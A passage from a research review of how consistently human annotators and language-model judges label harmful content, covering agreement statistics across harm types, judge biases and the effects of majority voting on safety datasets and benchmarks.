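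A trait also stays the same across all 150 prompts, so on its own it can explain only how strict someone is on average, not why that person is strict about drugs and lenient about guns. When Li and colleagues added combinations of traits, such as education together with empathy and other prosocial attitudes, the share explained rose from 2% to about 7%. The 27% for prompt features may be too high, because a statistical model with 42 features for only 150 prompts can fit some of the ratings by chance.

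### Agreement for each type of harm

DICES could provide a much better comparison, because its annotators answered separate questions about subjects such as unfair bias and misinformation. Aroyo and colleagues analyse only the overall label, but they released the separate answers, so other researchers could calculate agreement on each question. Comparing topics would be harder, because only 7% of the 350 conversations (roughly 25) are on medical topics, compared with about 22% (roughly 77) on racial ones.

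Two datasets report agreement separately for each type of harm. Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had regional teams write 24,051 prompts in six varieties of Arabic for *ArabicDialectSafety*, with two annotators for each type of harm. Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had four native speakers label 158 song segments of about 30 seconds each for *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*. The table also includes the multilingual tweets from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*.

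| Type of harm | Arabic prompts (Zaghouani and colleagues), Cohen's kappa | Punjabi songs (Kaur and colleagues), Fleiss's kappa | Tweets (*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*), Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.89 | – | 0.71 |
| Fraud or scams | 0.87 | – | 0.25 |
| Profanity | – | 0.84 | – |
| Hate speech | 0.84 | – | 0.50 (hateful, offensive or neutral) |
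| Self-harm | 0.82 | – | – |
| Bullying | 0.79 | – | – |
| Violence or harming others | 0.77 | 0.64 | – |
| Drugs | – | 0.75 | – |
| Harassment | 0.72 | – | – |
| Misogyny | – | 0.67 | – |
| Gang references | – | 0.50 | – |
| Casteism | – | −0.002 | – |

Annotators agreed most on adult content in both datasets that report it. In the Punjabi songs, they agreed most on profanity, and in the study by Dutta and colleagues, they agreed more on profanity than on toxicity. Annotators can often identify adult content and profanity from the words alone.

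Agreement on fraud is among the highest for the Arabic prompts, but kappa is only 0.25 for the tweets. The Arabic teams wrote their own harmful prompts and harmless counterparts, so a request for help with fraud was probably easy to recognise. The scams in the tweets were rare and harder to recognise.

The evidence on hate speech conflicts too. In the Arabic data, agreement on hate speech ranks third of seven categories, above self-harm and bullying. Among the seven questions that Gautam and colleagues asked about MeToo tweets, agreement was lowest on hate speech, though still fairly high. The Arabic annotators had to recognise hateful requests that their colleagues had written, while Gautam and colleagues' experts judged tweets from a real and often bitter argument.

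Some of the lowest values come from harms that hardly appeared. The four annotators of the Punjabi songs gave 632 yes-or-no labels for casteism, which means insulting or excluding people because of their caste. A kappa of −0.0016 would result if only one of those labels was a "yes". Raw agreement and chance agreement would then both be 99.7%. Nobody labelled any of the 158 segments as religious abuse, so its kappa can't be calculated. We can't tell from these songs whether people agree on casteism or religious abuse.

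The value for gang references also depends on few cases. If they were as common in the shared segments as in the full dataset, only about 15 of the 158 shared segments contained one, so changing a few labels could raise the value above that for violence or misogyny.

High raw agreement can hide the same problem. For *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a test of Korean cultural risks, three researchers checked 110 items that already had a risk category. They agreed 92.7% of the time on whether the category was right, and AC1 was 0.92, but Cohen's kappa was 0.17 because they accepted nearly all the categories. They disagreed more about whether an item was harmful than about its category or cultural fit.

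Comparisons between topics can mislead for a similar reason. In *The FRENK Datasets of Socially Unacceptable Discourse in Slovene and English* (2019), alpha was lower for the English comments on LGBT topics because the agreement expected by chance was higher. A reader might wrongly conclude that people disagreed more about abuse of LGBT people.

### Cases that divide annotators

Insults that rely on a stereotype can be hard to label because they contain no slur. An invented example is "Perhaps she should ask her husband to explain the budget." For *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (2022), annotators labelled comments that expressed sexism in many ways, some very subtle. Their agreement on whether a comment was sexist at all had an alpha of 0.60. That figure includes blatant comments, so agreement on the subtle ones alone may have been lower.

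The Punjabi annotators also recorded whether toxic lyrics were explicit, implicit or mixed, with a kappa of 0.61. Non-toxic segments had their own code, so part of that agreement is just agreement on which segments were toxic. Only 15% of the toxic segments in the full dataset were implicit. The kappa therefore doesn't show that the annotators could reliably recognise implied abuse.

Annotators find it easier to recognise sarcasm than to judge whether it is harmful. In *Let-Mi* (2021), two women and a man labelled misogyny in Levantine Arabic tweets. The two women agreed with each other slightly more (kappa 0.86) than either did with the man (0.82 and 0.81), and they agreed on tweets about subjects such as Botox. The annotators disagreed about sarcastic tweets regardless of gender, which *Let-Mi* attributes to differences in their sense of humour. One disputed tweet, which could be read as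 a joke or a threat, told someone to come to the protests because they seemed to want "a perfect slap".

People can agree quite well on whether a text is sarcastic. *Yor-Sarc* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.77 for sarcasm in Yoruba, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 in earlier English studies. Gautam and colleagues' experts also agreed well on sarcasm, although only 2.2% of the tweets were sarcastic. The annotators in *Let-Mi* may well have recognised the joke but disagreed about whether it excused the insult.

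Political questions also divide annotators, as the dispute over gun control in BeaverTails showed. For *SQuARe* (2023), annotators sorted questions by what made them sensitive. They were unanimous on 44% of the contentious questions, which might ask, for example, whether a country should bring back conscription, and on 60% of the questions that asked for a prediction.

Annotators also had trouble agreeing on what made a reply acceptable. They were unanimous on only 14% of the replies in a category for including different groups and 11% of those in a category for including different opinions. These low rates partly reflect the choice of labels, since two people can both find a reply about conscription acceptable but give different reasons.

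Legal conduct can still offend people's morals. Only 28% of the ethical questions in *SQuARe* got a unanimous label, the lowest share of the three types. An ethical question might be whether to tell a partner about a brief affair. Annotators had to decide why each question was sensitive, not whether an affair was wrong, so their moral views may explain only part of the disagreement. Singing about loyalty to a gang is also usually legal, but the Punjabi guidelines counted both references to gangs and praise for them as toxic. Annotators may disagree about a song if one hears the singer playing a character and another hears an endorsement.

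Some information has both harmful and legitimate uses. A nurse or researcher might ask which objects people use to injure themselves, but so might someone planning self-harm. The annotators in PluriHarms couldn't see who was asking. They also had to imagine an accurate answer instead of judging an actual reply, which might have included a helpline or left out the most dangerous details. Some may have rated the question as more harmful because they pictured a more detailed answer.

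Fiction raises a similar problem, because an annotator has to decide whether the story is the user's real purpose or a disguise for something else. For *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six university students labeled difficult prompts from the WildGuard collection. An annotator chose "uncertain safe" for a prompt that asked how to become the apprentice of a master poison-maker in a role-playing game. A prompt that asked for a comedy sketch about refugees that relied on misdirection got the label "uncertain harmful".

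The original dataset marked 70% of the selected prompts as adversarial, meaning written to trick a chatbot. The students changed 18.7% of these from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others. These figures measure the students' disagreement with the original labels, not with each other, but they fit the idea that a cover story makes harm harder to judge.

Even psychiatrists disagree when they rate advice about suicide and psychosis. In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists' ratings typically fell 0.60 points from the average for each reply when replies might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The paper emphasises suicide and self-harm, although the value for hallucinations was marginally higher than for either.

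The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is small, with a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.26 points. It may also partly reflect the quality of the replies, since the psychiatrists had less reason to give different scores if most of the ADHD replies were good. They disagreed least when the user's condition was moderate and most when it was severe. This is compatible with PluriHarms, because its middle levels describe how harmful a request is, not how ill the user is.

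In interviews, one of the psychiatrists put safety first, another wanted to keep the patient engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. If a chatbot immediately gave a suicidal user a crisis number and ended the conversation, the first psychiatrist might approve, while the second might worry that the user would feel dismissed.

### Disputes over category and severity

Annotators can agree that an item is harmful but disagree on the type of harm. Zaghouani and colleagues found higher agreement on whether a prompt was safe (kappa 0.88) than on the type of harm (0.81). Annotators disagreed, for example, on whether a prompt about pushing a colleague on the stairs or hitting him was bullying or harming others. A filter that blocks both types would treat the prompt the same way under either label. The label matters more if a company sends the two types to different teams or counts cases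 of bullying.

Other annotators agree that an item is harmful but disagree about how bad it is. In the study of German forum comments, annotators chose between "not sexist" and four labels for sexist comments. Alpha was 0.36 when the labels were treated as unordered and 0.64 when they were treated as a scale. Pairs of annotators gave exactly the same label 66% of the time and agreed on whether the comment was sexist 82% of the time. In the 16% between those figures, almost half of all disagreements, both annotators called the comment sexist but chose different labels for it.

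Treating labels as ordered made less difference in the FRENK datasets. The researchers compared professionals' labels for some Slovene comments with the label most non-professionals chose. Alpha for the type of unacceptable comment rose from 0.731 to 0.795 when they treated the types as steps on a scale.

Ferrao and colleagues used a scale with four levels: completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful and completely harmful. Among 225 prompts that at least two students had labelled, most disagreements were between adjacent levels. The researchers infer that students usually weren't disagreeing about whether a prompt was safe. But "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are adjacent, so a disagreement of one level can still be about whether a prompt is safe.

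Cohen's kappa was only 0.55 after the researchers reduced the scale to "safe" and "harmful". If both labels were equally common, raw agreement would be

Po = 0.50 + 0.55 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.775

which means that 22.5% of pairs disagreed about whether the prompt was safe. Pairs agreed on "completely harmful" 23.9% of the time and on "completely safe" 15.6% of the time, so at most 60.5% of pairs could have disagreed at all. On these assumptions, more than a third of the disagreements were about whether the prompt was safe.

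The scale also measures how certain students are that a prompt is harmful, not how severe the harm is. A student who is sure that a prompt asks for a mild insult should choose "completely harmful", as one did for a request to insult someone with a hairy back. Another student might suspect a bomb plot behind an innocent-looking story and choose "uncertain harmful". The study is therefore better evidence that people are unsure where harm begins than that they agree on what is harmful and dispute only its severity.

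*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* separates the two questions more clearly. Annotators first labelled tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, with a kappa of 0.50. They then decided whether the hateful tweets were violent, and kappa averaged 0.67, ranging from 0.45 to 0.79 across languages. They seem to have agreed more on whether hate was violent than on what counted as hate, although the second question had only two possible answers and covered only tweets already labelled hateful.

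Raters can disagree about severity by more than one level. One of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 for how well the chatbot explained its limits. Another psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. The two had very different standards for what a chatbot should tell users about itself and applied them consistently.

Clinicians using a detailed rubric can reach high agreement overall and still be far apart when they disagree. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians at Spring Health, the company that developed the test, rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians per conversation. They rated each of five aspects of safety as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". Alpha was 0.77, far higher than in the early trial of the same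 test. Yet the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for 27.5% of the 229 pairwise disagreements. Another 22.3% were between "best practice" and "suboptimal".

The scoring rule may explain why so many disagreements skipped the middle rating. The most serious failing a clinician finds decides the rating for that aspect. If a chatbot is supportive but gives no crisis number, a clinician who thinks the user needs one must choose "high potential for harm", while a colleague who sees no need for one can choose "best practice". The clinicians disagreed most often about whether the chatbot had guided the user to human care, and at least one of the three dissented in 34% of those ratings.

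## Do language models label harm more consistently than people?

Language models usually agree with each other about harm more than people do when both label similar texts under the same instructions. But they agree with people much less than with each other. A language model used in place of a human annotator (a "model judge") can therefore be very consistent without being a good guide to what people consider harmful.

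Researchers can measure how often different models give the same label, how often a model gives the same label as people, and how often one model repeats its own label when given the same item again. A high value for one doesn't guarantee a high value for the others. A program that labeled every comment hateful would always repeat its own labels and match a copy of itself, but it would be useless for telling hateful comments from others.

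### Posts about the 2024 US election

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, collected 97,696 posts from X about the 2024 presidential election. Six models labelled them, two each from OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama families. The researchers also paid 34 crowd workers in the United States to label a random sample of 1,000 posts. Three workers labelled each of these, using the same definitions as the models. The workers and models decided whether each of five labels applied to a post.

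| Label | Agreement between people | Agreement between models | Kappa between a three-model vote and the people's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 82.9%, kappa 0.43 | 91.0%, kappa 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 91.3%, kappa 0.32 | 94.8%, kappa 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Sensationalism | 68.3%, kappa 0.23 | 82.8%, kappa 0.60 | unclear |
| Speculation | 67.9%, kappa 0.21 | 78.8%, kappa 0.58 | 0.31 |
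| Satire | 92.1%, kappa 0.16 | 94.2%, kappa 0.53 | 0.23 |

(The published average for sensationalism in the last column lies outside its own published range, so one of the two must be a misprint.)

Models agreed with each other more than people did on every label, with kappa 0.30 to 0.37 higher. On satire, raw agreement was almost the same for both, but the label was rare. The figures imply that when one person called a post satire, another person did so about one time in five, while a second model agreed with the first slightly more than half the time. Wang and colleagues think the boundaries of satire are ambiguous, which is plausible because annotators had to guess whether an absurd claim was a joke.

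The human value for satire is also unreliable. The researchers calculated agreement between people in batches of 25 posts, and a typical batch would contain only one or two that anyone called satire. If one annotator marks a single post and another marks none, their kappa for that batch is zero. The models' values come from far more posts. Having so few marked posts per batch can't explain the gaps for speculation and sensationalism, because both labels were common and raw agreement differed by 11 and 15 percentage points.

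The paper's introduction makes people look more consistent than they were. It compares a mean alpha of 0.70 for the best combinations of models with 0.62 for the best sets of human annotators. Across all the human sets, average alpha was 0.11 to 0.21 for the four labels other than conspiracy.

Annotators' politics were related to their labels, most strongly for speculation, where the association was 0.27 (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Centrists and independents used the speculation label most. Annotators further to the right were more likely to call a post hate speech and slightly less likely to call it speculation.

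Wang and colleagues describe most of these effects as small. The effects are also less certain than the significance tests suggest, because the tests treated about 3,000 sets of labels from 34 people as separate observations. Three of those people were Republicans and six were conservative or very conservative, so one unusually strict person could produce a group difference. Party affiliation made no notable difference to the satire label, on which people agreed least.

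### Why models agree with each other but not with people

If models made their mistakes independently, two models that only moderately resembled the human majority would resemble each other even less. For yes-or-no labels, the expected correlation between the two models would be the product of their correlations with the human label. On hate speech, the six models' kappas with the people's majority averaged 0.38. Kappa is close to a correlation when both sides use a label about equally often, so independent mistakes would give a kappa between models of roughly

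0.38 × 0.38 ≈ 0.15

The actual value was 0.62. The models must therefore have had something in common that the human majority label did not capture.

Overlapping training data, which Wang and colleagues list among their study's limitations, is one likely cause. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so different models can learn to associate the same word with insults and make the same mistake when someone merely quotes it. Another possible explanation is that the models all applied the written definitions while some of the crowd workers skimmed them.

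Noise in the human labels also limits how closely a model can match them. With a kappa of 0.32 between individuals, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of three people a reliability of about 0.59. Even a model that perfectly predicted the average view of a very large crowd would correlate with that three-person average at only about 0.77 (√0.59). The three-model vote reached 0.43. For satire, the ceiling would be about 0.60, and the vote reached 0.23. These calculations are rough, partly because kappa also falls when models use a label more or less often than people do. But the gaps are large enough to suggest that the models shared a tendency to label these posts differently from the crowd.

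Models don't always agree closely with each other. In the Cisco study, three models given the same long definitions disagreed less often than three people did, but the ordinary models that Oesterling and colleagues examined disagreed with each other on roughly 10% to 20% of labels. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on hate speech in Bangla and found bias and substantial instability in their judgments.

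### GPT-4 against a crowd of 112

DICES-350 provides a much better human standard than labels from three people per post. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared five models with 112 DICES-350 annotators. This is an early result, and developers have since replaced all five models.

The researchers measured how well each model's labels correlated with the share of people who called a conversation unsafe.

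| Labels compared with the average of all 112 people | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Median individual annotator | 0.51 |
| GPT-4, safe or unsafe | 0.59 |
| Average of three random people | 0.72 |

GPT-4 did better than about four in five individual annotators, but this depended on the prompt. Its correlation was only 0.47 when it gave a rating without first analysing the conversation.

By the Spearman–Brown formula, one GPT-4 label predicted the crowd's average about as well as the average of 1.5 people's labels would. Adding more people would keep improving the human average, but running GPT-4 again would not remove a bias that it repeats every time.

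GPT-4's labels differed from most people's in systematic ways. It labeled 27 conversations safe that most people had labeled unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. It labeled 21 conversations unsafe that most people had labeled safe, and in 15 of them the chatbot had made a biased remark, such as a flattering stereotype, or had answered a hateful user neutrally. When Movva and colleagues split the 112 people into two random halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.95, so noise in the human labels can't account for these differences.

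### Model–human agreement in recent studies

Studies from 2026 report higher model–human agreement than the election study does, with kappas of about 0.6 to 0.7 for judgments of harm. Their samples and the human labels they use as a standard vary a lot.

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) used GPT-4o to label chatbot replies in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Bilingual annotators checked a sample of 3,000 replies. Kappa between GPT-4o and people averaged 0.64, close to the 0.67 among people on a subset. GPT-4o and people agreed most on harmful instructions (0.71) and health misinformation (0.70), and less on political manipulation and on gender and caste discrimination (both 0.61). They agreed least on prompts that the researchers had deliberately made tricky or ambiguous (0.56).

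These values include agreement on refusals, which people also find easy to recognise. In a separate review of 400 examples, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that the judge had labelled 33 unsafe replies safe and 15 harmless replies unsafe. In a sample like this one, a company relying on such a judge would miss harmful replies more often than it flagged harmless ones.

For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) collected conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, that users had posted on Reddit. One annotator sorted 2,123 of them into eight categories of harm and a "no-harm" category. Kappa between these labels and the most common answer from 20 models was 0.59. The sample was probably harder than ordinary use, because the researchers mostly chose conversations on which six screening models had been somewhat split. With only one annotator, the study can't show whether a second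 person would have agreed with the first more than the models did.

The annotator then revised the labels while looking at the models' answers, and the researchers scored the models against the revised labels. GPT-4o scored highest, with an accuracy of about 86%. Some of that accuracy may come from the revision. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a 2025 study of model-assisted annotation, annotators who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, which changed the distribution of labels. Models scored significantly higher against those labels.

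*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with the annotators' majority label on prompts that combine text and images. The 35 annotators each labelled 20 samples, and the published percentages fit a total of 180 items. On whether a chatbot's reply contained harmful content, GPT-4o matched the majority 92.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. Kappa was 0.87 for whether the reply contained a refusal and 0.90 for how severe the harm in the original request would be.

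Raw agreement on whether the reply was relevant to the question was 93.3%, higher than for harmful content, but kappa was lower (0.63) because nearly all the replies were relevant. Shi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's judgment is comparable to that of human experts. However, they don't report how often the annotators agreed with each other, so readers can't check whether GPT-4o matched the majority more often than a person would have.

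### An apology can change the verdict

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 model judges on 2,303 pairs of chatbot replies that trained safety annotators had already compared. Each judge labeled one reply in each pair as safer or marked a tie. Overall, the judges matched the human choice 62% to 71% of the time, but the rate varied by type of harm.

| Type of harm | Pairs | Agreement with people, lowest to highest judge |
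|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 1,152 | 66–78% |
| Toxicity | 428 | 64–70% |
| Sexually explicit content | 484 | 47–73% |
| Misinformation | 131 | 50–61% |
| Self-harm | 108 | 47–59% |

Agreement was lowest on self-harm, but with 108 pairs the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so self-harm may be no harder to judge than misinformation. On child sexual abuse material, two human specialists agreed with each other 97% of the time, far more often than any model agreed with them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant don't report how often people agreed with each other on self-harm, so the low rate there could reflect disagreement between people as well as poor judgment by the models.

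Different instructions may also have lowered agreement. The human annotators had a detailed rubric that the models did not see. If two replies were equally safe, people were encouraged to choose the better one, while the models were prompted to call a tie.

The judges were very consistent when they saw exactly the same pair again. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran each judge at a temperature of zero, a setting that should make a model give its most likely answer every time. Between 0% and 5.7% of answers changed on a second run. In the Civil Comments data, people changed their toxicity labels roughly a fifth of the time. The tasks differ, but models seem to repeat their answers more reliably than people do.

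Small changes unrelated to safety affected the judges much more than a second run did. In one test, the researchers took a reply, made a copy that opened with an apology, and asked the judges which version was safer. One copy apologised that it could not respond, then supplied the requested tweets claiming that "chemtrails" are real. The correct answer was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the apology almost every time. Command R, from Cohere, where both researchers worked, favoured the version without it by 49 percentage points, while the larger Command R Plus nearly always called a tie.

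The effects were smaller in a more realistic test, which compared replies from two different chatbots. Adding an apology to all of one chatbot's replies changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and changing which reply came first changed it by up to 29. Longer wording made little difference, although people often suspect model judges of preferring it.

Combining models helped somewhat. A panel of three judges with opposite biases was less sensitive to these features than most single judges, but apologies and position still affected it. A panel of the largest models agreed with people 71% of the time, no more often than the best single judge. This suggests that the models tended to make the same mistakes, because a majority vote should have removed many independent ones.

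Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not show the altered replies to people, who may also be swayed by an apology. But people would probably be swayed to different degrees, whereas one model used as the only judge would apply the same bias to every reply.

### Less noise, or one policy for everyone?

One argument for replacing annotators is cost. Wang and colleagues estimate that one crowd worker would take nearly eight hours and cost $130 to label 1,000 posts, while the models cost between $0.05 and $8.97. Supporters can also argue that consistency is valuable because a model that avoids careless slips would give the label a careful person would have given.

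Researchers could test this by comparing a model with a large crowd. If the model only removes noise, it should match the crowd's average almost as well as a second large crowd would. Movva and colleagues in effect ran this test, and GPT-4 fell well short, with 0.59 against 0.95. The 2026 studies described here had too few people per item to repeat the test, so they can't show whether newer models come closer.

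A more direct test would be to have people who disagreed with a model label the item again without seeing the model's answer. If their first labels were slips, many of their new labels should be closer to the model's. None of these studies ran this test. The annotator in *AICompanionBench* reconsidered, but could see the models' answers.

Critics argue that a consistent model replaces a range of human views with a single policy, which its developer may never have written down. GPT-4 judges advice leniently and stereotypes strictly, which looks like such a policy. Researchers can test the criticism by checking whether models reproduce the differences between people. Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe. They compared White annotators with Black, Asian and Latine annotators in turn, and GPT-4's predictions had a near-zero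 correlation with the actual differences each time. But the groups were small, so many of those differences may have been due to chance, which no model could have predicted.

Another approach is to tell a model to answer as a particular person. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) tried this with invented characters, such as a white British woman called Olivia. On a dataset of abuse aimed at chatbots, six of the eight characters matched no human annotator in one version of the test. Programs trained on the characters' labels also did worse when tested on human labels. The evidence so far supports the critics, but it comes from older models and a few datasets.

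GPT-4's labels were closer to the crowd's average than most individuals' labels were, but they also showed leanings that the crowd did not share. A company that wants every annotator to apply one written policy may not mind losing the range of human views, provided the model applies that policy rather than its own leanings. Bavaresco (2025) describes JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of more than 70,000 items with human judgments, on which models did well at some tasks and poorly at others, and recommends checking a model against people on the specific task before using it as a judge.

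Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, propose a more limited role for language models, which is to compare classifiers. They had three small models label English and Spanish posts from three hate speech datasets. The best model's kappa with the human majority was only 0.30 to 0.34, and the other two were close to zero, while people's kappas with the consensus of their fellow annotators ranged from 0.46 to 0.85. The models had no definition of hate speech and could answer with only one word, so stronger models with a proper policy might do much better. Yet when they tested a set of hate speech classifiers against the models' labels, the classifiers ranked in much the same order as they did against human labels.

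Poor labels can still produce a good ranking if the mistakes are unrelated to the classifiers being ranked. Suppose a judge mislabels a random share e of posts. A classifier with a true accuracy of a will then appear to have an accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With e = 0.3, classifiers that are 90% and 80% accurate appear to be 66% and 62% accurate. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, but the better classifier still ranks higher. The ranking can be wrong when the judge's mistakes favour one system. For example, if one chatbot apologises more than another, a judge like GPT-4 Turbo could rank it as safer even when its replies are just as harmful.

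## What is lost when disputed labels become a single answer?

A majority vote removes annotators' slips, but it also hides how many people disagreed. When researchers use only a few annotators per item, the winning label also depends on which people they happened to pick.

### Three annotators, two opposite labels

Suppose 40% of a population would call the chatbot's reply about leftover antibiotics unsafe, and researchers choose three of these people at random. "Unsafe" wins if at least two of them choose it, which happens with probability

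3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

or about 35% of the time. If another project labels the same reply with a different three people, the two panels reach opposite labels with probability

2 × 0.352 × 0.648 = 0.456

or about 46% of the time.

| Annotators | Majority says "unsafe" | Two such panels reach opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 46% |
| 5 | 32% | 43% |
| 11 | 25% | 37% |
| 101 | 2% | 4% |

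Voting works much better against careless mistakes. If a reply breaks a written rule and each annotator has an independent 90% chance of noticing, a majority of three is right 97% of the time, and adding annotators makes the label more accurate. When people hold different views, a larger panel only makes the label more likely to match the larger group's answer. A panel of 101 would almost always call the antibiotics reply safe, but that result is not evidence that the other 40% are wrong. In DICES, about a hundred annotators per conversation produced a stable majority label that still differed from the expert label on 34% of conversations.

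Ties can make the loss worse. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of English tweets about immigration and Brexit. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and a control group of three other people labelled the tweets for hate speech. On some tweets, all three immigrants saw hate and nobody in the control group did, but the reverse never happened. The organisers broke ties at random, so chance decided whether the dataset recorded these tweets as hateful.

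Six people can't represent everyone in either group, but recruiting more annotators from general crowd-work sites would not have helped the immigrants' view win. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that people with relevant experience of abuse are scarce on these sites, so a majority vote will usually go against them when they disagree with the other annotators.

### What a classifier's score can mean

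Developers usually test a classifier against majority labels. A perfect score then means that the classifier matches the majority on every item, but many annotators may still disagree with its answers. If annotators split 60 to 40 on an item, no single answer can match more than 60% of them.

Gordon and colleagues calculated this limit for several datasets after correcting for annotators' inconsistency. For web pages rated by how adult their content was, a classifier that always gave the majority label would match 79.5% of individual labels, compared with 79.1% without the correction. Very little of the disagreement therefore came from people contradicting themselves.

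On Civil Comments, a popular classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.973 against the majority labels but only 0.726 against the corrected individual labels. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The classifier's recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499, meaning it caught 83% of the comments that most annotators called toxic but matched only half of the individual "toxic" labels.

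The imaginary classifier that always gives the majority label had a ROC AUC of 0.734, which Gordon and colleagues treat as the highest score any classifier could reach. But a classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could score higher. The imaginary classifier answers only yes or no, so it gives the same rank to a comment that 45% of people find toxic and one that nobody does. No classifier could beat it on accuracy, because accuracy is measured with a single answer for each comment.

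The Brexit tweets were part of the second Learning with Disagreements competition, in which research teams tried to predict how annotators would divide over abusive or offensive texts. Leonardelli and colleagues compared the predictions of 14 of the best systems with the majority labels. On the items where annotators were most evenly split, the predicted label differed from the majority label 46% of the time.

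People would not have done much better than this near-chance result. If a population splits 60 to 40 on an item, the majority votes of two random panels of five would differ 43% of the time. Some of the competition's "correct" labels also came from random tie-breaks, which no system could have predicted.

### Tests that leave out the disputed items

Researchers can avoid low scores by testing only on items that people agree about. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) used a harmlessness test with 500 pairs of chatbot replies. The researchers included a pair only if four crowd workers independently agreed on which reply was more harmless, and they say this requirement helps to ensure high-quality data.

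The requirement does remove careless labels, but it removes most disputed pairs as well. If 95% of people would choose the same reply, four random people agree 81% of the time. If the split is 60 to 40, they agree only

0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴ = 0.155

or about 16% of the time. A clear pair is therefore about five times as likely to enter the test as a disputed one. Even among the disputed pairs that do get in, about one in six carries the minority's answer, because four people from the smaller group happened to be chosen together.

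Kundu and colleagues used the test to compare programs that score chatbot replies. A program trained on an AI system's judgments of which reply was best for humanity did better than one trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The result is good evidence about fairly clear cases, but it can't show which program would score disputed replies better, or whose view either program's scores would reflect. Kundu and colleagues also had crowd workers compare finished chatbots in open conversation, where nobody had filtered the replies for agreement.

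Gordon and colleagues object to dropping disputed items because users will still post such comments, and still disagree about them, once the classifier is running. Dropping disputed items from the test would also have made the systems in the 2023 competition look far more reliable, because their scores were high on items with strong agreement and fell dramatically as agreement decreased.

### Eight evaluators and the same replies

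Researchers often let an automatic evaluator choose the single answer, and the result can then depend on which evaluator they use. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same set of replies from two older chatbots, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One evaluator looked for phrases that signal a refusal, three were safety classifiers, and four were versions of GPT-4o with different instructions. The first author also labelled 1,040 of the replies.

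All eight evaluators agreed on 89% of those replies, calling 918 harmless and 10 harmful. As with other rare labels, the high overall agreement hides a lot of disagreement about which replies are harmful. Of the 122 replies that at least one evaluator called harmful, all eight agreed on only 10.

Depending on the evaluator and the chatbot, the measured rate of harmful replies ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Six of the eight evaluators put the two chatbots within a percentage point of each other, but the other two pointed in opposite directions:

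| Who labelled the replies | Llama 2: harmful | Llama 3: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| The first author | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

A developer could conclude that Llama 3 was the more robust model using the HarmBench classifier, or the less robust one using OpenAI Moderation. Only the difference found with OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the human labels showed little difference between the models.

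The cutoff also affected the harm rate for one version of GPT-4o, which rated replies from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Another version used a scale from 0 to 10, and its rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% whatever the cutoff, because it scored nearly every reply close to 0 or 10.

Some of the disagreement was due to error. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the first author considered harmless, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool seems to have flagged these replies for their subject without detecting that they were refusals.

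Other differences came from the definition of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one version of GPT-4o treated it as a parody. The first author counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly do harm, but counted instructions for weapons or hacking as harmful even if they wouldn't work. Another annotator could reasonably have reversed those rules. The study has only one person's labels, so it can't measure how often other people would have agreed with those labels.

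Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers that test chatbots in this way and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many of the others took their definition from earlier work or from whatever the evaluator counted as harmful.

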